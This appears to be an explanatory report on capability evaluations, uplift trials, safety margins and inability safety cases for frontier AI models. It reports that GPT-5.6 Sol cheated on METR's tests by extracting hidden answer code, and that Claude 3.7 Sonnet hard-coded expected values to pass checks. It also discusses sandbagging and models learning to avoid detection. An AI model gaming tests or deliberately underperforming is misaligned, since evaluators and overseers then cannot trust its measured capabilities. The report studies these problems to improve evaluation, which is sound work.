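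### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is especially important for testing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and retrain. Developers cannot rely on these models' refusals, because users can train them away, and they cannot withdraw a model after releasing it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous the larger one could become by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

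The resulting versions still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold in both areas. gpt-oss might be slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but OpenAI did not think it advanced the frontier substantially. These results contributed to the company's decision to release the models.

This comes closer to an upper bound than ordinary testing does, because OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than almost anyone who might misuse the model. If its specialists could not reach the threshold, a small group with less of both would probably fail too. But the conclusion depends on o3 being below the threshold, and it may have been only slightly below it. OpenAI had described its models of that period as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices with known biological threats. The study also covers only the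 training methods of 2025, while the published models will remain available to people with better methods.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, it was sometimes difficult to decide what counted as a success. METR summarises a model's ability on software tasks as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR could cite that estimate to support its conclusion that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement.

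GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's capability tests. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's capability depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

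| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The numbers spread so widely because METR has few long tasks. According to the news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer and finds the length at which that chance is 50%, so a handful of results on long tasks can move the estimate a long way. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

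None of the scoring methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Someone making an absence claim should lean towards the higher figure, since the claim has to hold for the model at its most capable. But METR does not consider its tasks reliable anywhere near 270 hours, and it regards none of the three estimates as robust. Even the lowest estimate exceeds the eight-hour upper end of Anthropic's old checkpoint.

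METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This inference is reasonable but indirect. It assumes that the competing models are themselves below the threshold, and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company under assessment. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

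A model had cheated this way before. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to speed up a program, it achieved a genuine sevenfold improvement, then broke something with further changes and passed the checks by writing in the expected values. Glazunov and Brand had recommended tests that a computer can verify with certainty, but such verification helps only if the model can't tamper with it or find the answers.

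### When a failed test limits the risk

A model's failure on a proxy task sets an upper limit on risk only under certain assumptions, which Redwood Research details. One is that the testers are at least as good at getting results from the model as the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model. The contractors have less than everyone who works on open-source AI combined, but they can read the same published methods that a terrorist could.

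For the result to hold, conditions also have to stay much as they were during the test. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the tests as tools and training methods improve, and respond if the model becomes dangerous. It cannot do this once the model is published or stolen, so from the start it has to allow for future elicitation.

The model must perform as well as it can, or the testers need a way to make it do so. A general reluctance to do harm is fairly easy to deal with, because it shows up in many situations and ordinary training for helpfulness will probably remove it. A model that held back on only a few important tasks would be harder to deal with. If a developer fine-tunes the model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five, the model might underperform on just one of the test tasks, which the fine-tuning would not have included.

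Redwood Research did not think that the models of the time could do this reliably, so it considered simple prompting sufficient if a developer could justify the same belief. The developer might show, for example, that the model cannot plan how to underperform, or that its scores follow the usual trend from smaller models to larger ones. By 2026, the belief was harder to justify. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

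Fine-tuning can overcome deliberate underperformance only if the people running it can recognise or demonstrate good work. They may not be able to when a model's best approach is unlike a person's. AI agents working on RE-Bench checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate the experts could have made them worse. Reinforcement learning does not need human examples, but a model could avoid trying the strategies that work, leaving training with nothing to strengthen. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose strategies and check that the model carries them out, but they would have to think of the right strategy.

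Developers can test some of these assumptions by using password-locked models as positive controls, preferably alongside models that underperform for other reasons. But they need the model's full score on a skill for comparison, so they can't run this test on an ability that nobody has yet managed to bring out.

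## Trials of whether a model helps people

A capability test measures what a model can do when skilled testers operate it, but some thresholds concern what other people could do with the model's help. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes one of Anthropic's thresholds as covering models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons, including biological ones.

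A model's test score can't settle whether the model helps people. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. She may also be able to find the same information with a search engine, in which case the model adds nothing. The relevant quantity is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with their other resources. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses the internet for comparison because it is the most easily accessible alternative.

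In an uplift trial, the organisers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, then compare the two groups. If participants could choose, the more motivated or skilled ones might all pick the model, and the organisers couldn't separate the model's effect from that of motivation or skill. The control group can use the internet but not AI. The organisers also fix the endpoint, the outcome that decides the comparison, before they see any results. Otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and report only the most favourable.

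### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

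An independent statistician assigned 77 participants to the model group and 76 to the internet group. The model group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Hong and colleagues blocked the internet group's access to all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their samples did not.

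The endpoint was completing all three core tasks. After the sessions ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for one task to match what their own staff could achieve. They did so before the analysts learned who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either group.

Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. The other results looked slightly better for the models. For example, 68.8% of the model group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked.

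Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any improvement at 85.5%. They planned this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the endpoint they had registered.

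### No significant difference, and no important difference

A trial can find "no significant difference" even when the model helps. With three people in each group, a trial would almost never find a significant difference, however useful the model was. Hong and colleagues started from the assumption that the models have no effect and designed their trial to detect an improvement. Failing to detect one neither refutes nor confirms that assumption.

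Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof, as does the one-sided test against a threshold success rate. The organisers first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies inside it. If the smallest change that matters is one that doubles or halves the success rate, the interval for the ratio must lie between 0.5 and 2. A developer claiming that a capability is absent needs only the upper limit, because a model that hinders novices is no danger in this respect.

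The table applies this margin to the two estimates from the trial and to two imaginary larger trials.

| Trial | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within a factor of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | no | no |
| Hong and colleagues, all tasks combined | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | no | no |
| Imaginary larger trial | 1.05 | 0.80 to 1.38 | no | yes |
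| Imaginary very large trial | 1.30 | 1.10 to 1.54 | yes | yes |

In the last row, the model definitely helps, but by less than the organisers consider important. Neither estimate from the real trial rules out a doubling. If the combined estimate is roughly log-normal, which fits the published figures, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is about one in eight. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, which is too strong if a doubling counts as substantial.

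The main comparison is weak because it rests on nine successes. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with the models, giving them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the internet group's observed rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the models made no difference, a trial would need roughly 460 people in each group, six times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate itself.

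### Who chooses the margin

The same data can pass or fail depending on the margin. Doubling a 6.6% success rate adds fewer than seven successes per hundred people. When the effect is measured as a difference instead of a ratio, the interval for the core tasks runs from about 10 percentage points worse with the models to 7 points better. The trial therefore excludes an improvement of 15 points, which one of its organisers gives as an example of a larger uplift (METR, 2026).

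When few people succeed, a difference in success rates is easier to interpret than a ratio, since doubling a tiny number still gives a tiny number. A ratio may matter more if very many people could try. In May 2025, Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Both of Hong and colleagues' intervals end at 2.62, just below 2.8. But Hong and colleagues had not registered 2.8 as their margin in advance, and anyone who adopts it now already knows that the result will pass.

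The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. On that view, an uplift well below fivefold might still be important. These are opinions about a chain of events that nobody has measured, but setting a margin requires some judgement of this kind.

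### Written plans as a substitute

Anthropic applied its cut-offs to a much shorter kind of trial. It gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
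|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Both ratios are below 2.8, but Anthropic decided that Opus 4 was too close to the cut-off to rule out the dangerous capability, and released it with stricter safeguards. The arithmetic supports this caution, because the interval for Opus 4's ratio extends well above 2.8 whether the ± figures are standard deviations or 95% margins of error. For Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared, the interval stays below 2.8 if the figures are standard deviations but goes slightly above it if they are 95% margins of error.

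The ratio also depends heavily on the control group. If those few people had scored 22%, the same plans written with Opus 4 would have exceeded the lower cut-off. And since they scored 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4, so no model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5. (Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative.)

A plan's score measures how much relevant knowledge a person can gather and organise with a model's help, but it is a poor measure of whether she could carry the plan out. Anthropic calls such trials substantially weaker proxies for real situations, which also involve hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Every participant made at least one critical error, so a model can more than double the average score without anyone producing a workable plan. These errors are limited evidence that the participants would have failed,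 because someone with months to spend could discover an error when a step went wrong and try again.

A study of computer-based tasks shows how much the choice of task matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices models from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outperformed experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and they alternated between working with and without models instead of being assigned at random.

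The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so some novices evidently failed to get the best from them. This is an elicitation gap on the human side. Hong and colleagues also saw possible signs of one, since 40% of the participants given models never uploaded an image to them. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more practice would have helped.

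Few developers had reported even a planning trial by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six companies in its table, although Hong and colleagues cite an earlier text-based study by OpenAI. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reports that people using the model in a virology planning trial averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. Any argument that relies on the plans being flawed becomes weaker as error counts fall.

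### Stronger models before the results

Planning trials are quick enough to fit between training a model and releasing it, but laboratory trials are not. According to METR, the 2025 trial took a four-person team more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out in August, so the model group used different models at different times. They published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. That same month, Anthropic cited this delay as a major reason the evidence from laboratory trials remained ambiguous.

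A finding that the old models were safe would not automatically apply to new ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on a reanalysis of the participants' conversations with the models. On one task, Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%, not 21%.

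That figure may be too high for the whole group, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. But better answers don't necessarily lead to better laboratory results, and no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published.

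Software does have a trial with newer models, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups had a model, the trial measures the gain from a newer model, not the uplift over internet access alone. The same design could help with biology's timing problem, because a short comparison of a new model with one already tested would show whether an older laboratory result was still a reasonable guide.

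### The case for running them anyway

Before the 2025 trial, experts disagreed about how far novices could get with only the internet. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet and 27% with models, but both figures were too high. The trial's organiser writes in METR's account that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk as a result. The finding about unaided novices is still useful despite the wide interval for the models' effect, because anyone estimating risk needs that starting rate.

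The comparison is only useful if the tasks are neither too hard nor too easy, because even a useful model can make little difference to the result when almost everyone fails or succeeds. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and basic tasks, and found no uplift because nearly everyone did well, including those without Claude. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots to estimate the starting success rate before the main trial.

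The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for testing models. METR proposes running laboratory trials of several models at once about every six months, to check whether the quicker tests used at each release still predict what people can do. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap, but dividing the same participants among more models would leave fewer in each group and widen the intervals.

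The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards if a trial finds more uplift than expected, so it does not suit open-weight models. It also assumes that a few months of higher risk are tolerable. Trials of whether models help experts design new weapons would be harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and original research has no established procedure to be graded against.

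## Safety margins between tests and thresholds

Results from quick capability tests go out of date just as those from slow laboratory trials do, because a model that fails a test in January may pass it in June with better tools. A developer who releases a model without stricter safeguards therefore needs a result that will stay true for a while, so developers keep a safety margin between the measured capability and the threshold.

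### Sources of error and the guard band

Measurement error is the easiest to estimate of the errors a margin has to cover. The top of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was 2.2 times METR's best estimate. Weak elicitation can cause much larger errors. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's security tests rose twentyfold with tools and repeated attempts. The margin also has to cover improvement before the next test. People may find better prompts, connect new software or fine-tune the model, and the developer may train a somewhat better version without repeating all the tests.

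Product testers allow for measurement error with a guard band, a gap between the specified limit and the last reading they accept. Suppose a steel pin must be no more than 10 mm thick, and a gauge's readings vary around the true thickness with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm. A factory that accepted every reading up to 10 mm would pass almost half of the pins that are very slightly too thick. If it accepts only readings up to 9.984 mm, which is 1.645 standard deviations below the limit, a pin that is too thick has at most a 5% chance of passing. Similarly, the skin-image firm needs 962 correct answers out of 1,000 to claim at least 95% accuracy, which is a guard band of 1.2 percentage points. With 10,000 photographs, the band would shrink to about 0.4 points.

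The factory can calculate its guard band because it can measure a pin of known thickness many times and see how much the readings vary. A developer can't do the same because it has no model known to have, say, half the capability that a threshold specifies. A positive control can show whether a test detects a skill, but not how close a model without the skill is to acquiring it. People can also keep finding ways to draw more capability out of a model after it has been tested, whereas a pin's thickness stays the same.

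### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic intended its tests to trigger at a lower level of capability than the one it was concerned about. It aimed for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute also accounts for better training methods. If a new model performs as well as an older one would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute is four times as high, even if it used no more compute. To estimate effective compute, a developer can train a series of models with the same methods but increasing compute, plot their performance against compute, and find the point on the curve that matches the new model's performance. Anthropic suggested cross-entropy loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, as one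 possible measure of performance.

As an illustration, if loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, a fourfold increase in compute would lower the loss by 6.7% and a sixfold increase by 8.6%. The whole buffer corresponds to a modest change in a general score, and the formula does not measure how much that change would help someone trying to build a weapon.

Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so it made the buffer larger than fourfold. A model that fell just short of triggering the tests could grow fourfold before the next round and still be below the level of concern by a factor of 1.5. This would allow training to continue during testing. Anthropic also planned to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The threshold itself included part of the allowance for elicitation, because it covered anything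 a model could do after further work costing less than 1% of what its original training cost.

The buffer also had to allow for some mistakes. If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop offering the model to new customers, but it expected the buffer to make complete withdrawals rare. Once a model had grown fourfold, however, the remaining factor of 1.5 had to cover both training during the tests and any elicitation error.

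In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that its tests in one unnamed domain were "not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It also reported that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought substantial under-elicitation unlikely. But weak elicitation makes a model look further below a threshold than it is, and in at least one domain Anthropic had not established how much error the buffer could cover.

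Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This reasoning holds only if the dangerous ability also improves smoothly. If a task has 20 independent steps and the model must get every one right, raising its success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from about 1% to 36%. A general score could improve steadily over the same period and give little warning of that jump.

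### The fourfold or six-month rule

Anthropic's October 2024 policy dropped the sixfold buffer. The May 2025 version required full testing when a model became "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one. A model met this standard if its results on automated tests in risk-relevant areas showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

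Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. It measured the six months in calendar time because it had no metric for gains from elicitation.

Full testing had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. Anthropic allowed for the possibility that someone would steal the model or modify it through the company's own fine-tuning products in the following months, though it found these effects very difficult to estimate. Testers also had to forecast informally how much results would improve before the next round of testing. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could limit the increase to less than fourfold until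 the stronger safeguards were in place.

The same document does give a rough figure for elicitation gains. To define a different threshold, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after pretraining were equivalent to multiplying compute by about three each year, or about 1.7 over six months. A model that stayed just short of both triggers could therefore have improved by a factor of 4 × 1.7, or about 6.9, since its last full test. Under the earlier three-month rule, the factor would have been about 5.3. By this estimate, a sixfold buffer would have covered the three-month interval but not the six-month one.

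Anthropic chose the longer interval because it had found that testing every three months made its teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. More careful elicitation makes a test less likely to underestimate a model's capabilities, but a longer wait leaves more time for those capabilities to improve between tests. Nobody can calculate the best interval without measuring both effects.

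### How the margin grows with the interval

Task length shows the effect of the interval more clearly than effective compute because it is a more concrete scale. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every d months, a developer who tests every t months needs a margin of 2^(t/d) to cover the improvement between tests. The table illustrates this factor for some assumed rates.

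| Task length doubles every | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months | Tests every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 89 days | 2.0 | 4.1 | 17.2 |

A six-month interval between tests needs a margin of about 2.8 times if the doubling time is four months, and about 4.1 times if it is 89 days. These margins are not comparable with Anthropic's factors of four and six, because a model with four times the effective compute does not necessarily complete tasks four times as long.

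Measurement error increases the margin a developer needs. Suppose a policy set its threshold at a time horizon of eight hours, and a developer relied on METR's estimate of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If time horizons doubled every four months, models six months later would have a time horizon of about 7.6 hours, just under the threshold. But if the true starting figure was 350 minutes, the top of METR's range, they would reach about 16.5 hours. To cover both the measurement error and the improvement, the threshold would have to be about 6.1 times the measured horizon, which could then be no more than 79 minutes. Allowing for weak elicitation would require a larger margin.

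The full factor applies if the developer releases new models between tests on the grounds that an earlier one was well below the threshold. If the developer fully tests every model before release, the margin has to cover only what people could add to that model afterwards, which might be much less.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind creates its margin by setting a lower threshold as a warning. Its main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its approach, it planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. These alerts are meant to show when a model might reach a critical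 level before the next full assessment.

The margin between an alert threshold and a critical capability level is adequate only if capabilities don't cross it between two assessments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* finds this assumption in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model is below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular testing interval will stay below the critical level. The reviewers point out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful, so the developer is working to improve them. They recommend that the written safety argument specify what behaviour would show that the argument no longer holds.

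Google DeepMind can test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for its safety buffer. This helps only if the company notices in time, and its own tests are one of the main ways to notice. Under the 2026 framework, a full assessment comes before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has gained enough capability to undermine the case that its risk is acceptable. Shorter tests can help the company decide whether one is needed.

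The thresholds have also become more flexible. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework attached a specific alert threshold to a set of evaluations. The 2026 version allows alert thresholds to be based on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. This flexibility can correct for a poor test, but it makes it harder for an outsider to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

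When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, usually involving safeguards. If it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level is distant, it may instead change the threshold. That would be sensible if the threshold had been set far too low, but a company that can change a threshold after a model has crossed it has to justify the change carefully. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar exception for tests that proved too cautious, and required an update to the policy before training could continue.

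Models have already passed the alert threshold without reaching the critical level. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was more capable but still below the critical level. The alert led to additional testing, as intended. But once a model reaches the alert threshold, the developer can no longer rely on the assumption about models below it and has to rule out the critical capability directly.

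Google DeepMind also varies its allowance for elicitation by threshold. Other people may put much more effort than its testers into getting dangerous help from a model, so it accepts that its tests for this should be conservative. But it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort than Google into using models for AI research. For the AI research threshold, it can also look at how much its own research has sped up, which reduces its reliance on proxy tasks.

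### Margins in the EU code and current policies

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) brings safety margins into the EU's system. Commitment 4, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to specify criteria for accepting systemic risks and to use them in deciding whether to develop, release or use a model. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the assessment before release must include a safety margin that accounts for gaps or limitations in earlier evaluations and for the risk that someone could get around the safeguards. The margin therefore matters even when a developer accepts that a model has a dangerous capability and relies on safeguards.

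The companies' own policies now give few numbers. The table compares the two Anthropic versions described above with its July 2026 policy and Google DeepMind's current framework.

| Policy | Change that prompts a new assessment | Time limit | Size of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold rise in effective compute | 3 months | Sixfold in effective compute |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Fourfold rise in effective compute | 6 months | "Sufficiently" below the threshold |
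| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model judged significantly more capable | A report every 3–6 months | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A new frontier model or a material rise in capability | None in months | Alert threshold "marginally earlier" |

In the July 2026 version, Anthropic mentions the fourfold and sixfold figures only in its record of past changes. It now publishes Risk Reports, which cover its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Between reports, it separately analyses the risks of any model it releases that it judges significantly more capable than all those it has already analysed. If it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These rules still limit how old an analysis can become, but they don't specify how far below a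 threshold a model must be.

A safety margin matters less than it used to for some thresholds. Anthropic plans to keep its stricter safeguards against help with known chemical and biological weapons, so for models with those safeguards, it no longer needs to show a margin below the threshold that requires them. It would still need a margin to argue that a model is safely below a higher threshold with more demanding safeguards.

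### Is a rough margin better than none?

A safety margin may seem arbitrary when nobody has validated the scale it is measured on. Anthropic's sixfold buffer in effective compute was larger than its fourfold testing interval, but that does not explain why a sixfold gap would be enough for a biological or cyber threshold. Trusting such a number too much can also do harm. Under the 2025 rule, a model below both triggers skipped further testing, even though a new tool might have made it much more dangerous before it reached the six-month trigger.

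The objection applies more strongly to the sixfold buffer than to the fourfold trigger. A buffer is supposed to show that a model is a safe distance from danger, so its scale has to be related to danger. A trigger only has to indicate that a model has changed enough to be worth testing again. A crude measure can do that, and if it triggers too early, the main consequence is an unnecessary test.

Because Anthropic had committed to a specific number for the buffer, its reviewers could establish that the tests in one domain were not designed to meet it, and the company had to disclose this. It would be much harder to show that a developer had fallen short of "sufficiently far", since the developer also decides what is sufficient. A rough margin is therefore better than none if the developer uses it as a reason to test or strengthen safeguards early. But it is weak evidence that a model lacks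 a capability, and a developer should not cite it as though it were a guard band.

Developers could base margins on better evidence by recording how much measured capability rises between tests and comparing the increase with their forecasts. If the next interval is statistically like the previous ten, the chance that it will bring a larger increase than any of them is one in eleven. To reduce that chance to 5%, a developer would need records from 19 intervals, or nine and a half years of testing every six months. The rate of progress would also have to stay roughly constant over that period, and the records would not include any ability that the tests failed to elicit.

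## Written arguments that a model lacks an ability

A safety margin doesn't protect against a danger nobody tested for. Suppose a model solves 3 of 40 security problems. To conclude that it couldn't help an untrained person attack a power station, the developer also has to assume that the problems require the same skills as the attack, that the testers got the model's best performance, and that the attacker has no easier way to carry it out.

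An inability argument is a written, structured case, supported by evidence, that a model cannot cause a given harm. It is one kind of safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The system is assumed to be unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A developer could also argue that safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm, or that a capable model would reliably behave well. Inability is the simplest of the three arguments because it holds even without safeguards.

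### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show what such an argument might look like for cyber attacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Their top claim, that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is too broad to test directly, so they break it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it.

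Written arguments that a model lacks an ability mostly use two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, an argument might treat cyber risk as acceptable if the risk from each kind of attack is acceptable. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that testers can check. For example, a model might count as poor at finding security flaws if it fails a set of exercises in which it has to find them. Each step is valid only if an assumption, called a side-claim, is true. Decomposition assumes that the list of parts is complete, and substitution, in this example, assumes that the exercises represent the real task.

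The template first divides attacks into known and novel kinds, then divides the known kinds into scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, a person without technical training wants to attack national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model would not raise this person's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next type of attacker. The proxy tasks come below the scenario, and the test results come below the tasks, along with a claim that the testers did not under-elicit the model's abilities.

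Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, a company rushing to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of scenarios may have gaps. A hostile state may have better training data than the testers. The developer should answer each defeater, perhaps by having outsiders check the choice of tasks, working with national security agencies, or setting a more cautious threshold.

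The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. This can matter because a reader might accept each premise on its own and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. For example, if an argument depends on ten independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the premises are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

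### Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should have to publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests. They identify three assumptions about existing models, and consider all three easier to justify when the danger is human misuse than when it is a model acting on its own.

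| Assumption | If people misuse the model | If the model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators have considered all the important threats | Possible to justify if they can find every route that attackers could find | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous task | Possible with expert knowledge of the threat | Unclear how, because the model may work in ways no human would |
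| The testers got the model's full relevant ability | Possible if they have better access to the model than attackers do | Unclear how, because they need to get close to the model's true limit |

The second assumption holds only if the dangerous task requires the ability that the proxy tests. A hiker who fails a map-reading test may still reach the village by following the river. Similarly, a model that fails a proxy task may still be able to do the dangerous one another way.

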